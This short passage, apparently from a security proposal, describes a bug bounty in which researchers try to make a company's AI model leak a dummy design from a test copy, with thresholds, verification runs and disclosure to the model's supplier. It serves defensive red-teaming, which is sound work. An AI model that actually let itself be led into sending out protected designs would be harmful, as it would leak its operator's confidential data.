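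The company could also offer a small bounty on the test copy. To claim it, a researcher would have to make the assistant send out the dummy design in at least 2 of 100 attempts, and submit the records of all 100. The engineers would then run the attack several hundred times before accepting or rejecting the claim. If the attack also works on the rented model without the company's tools, the engineers should ask the researcher's permission to pass it to the model's supplier.
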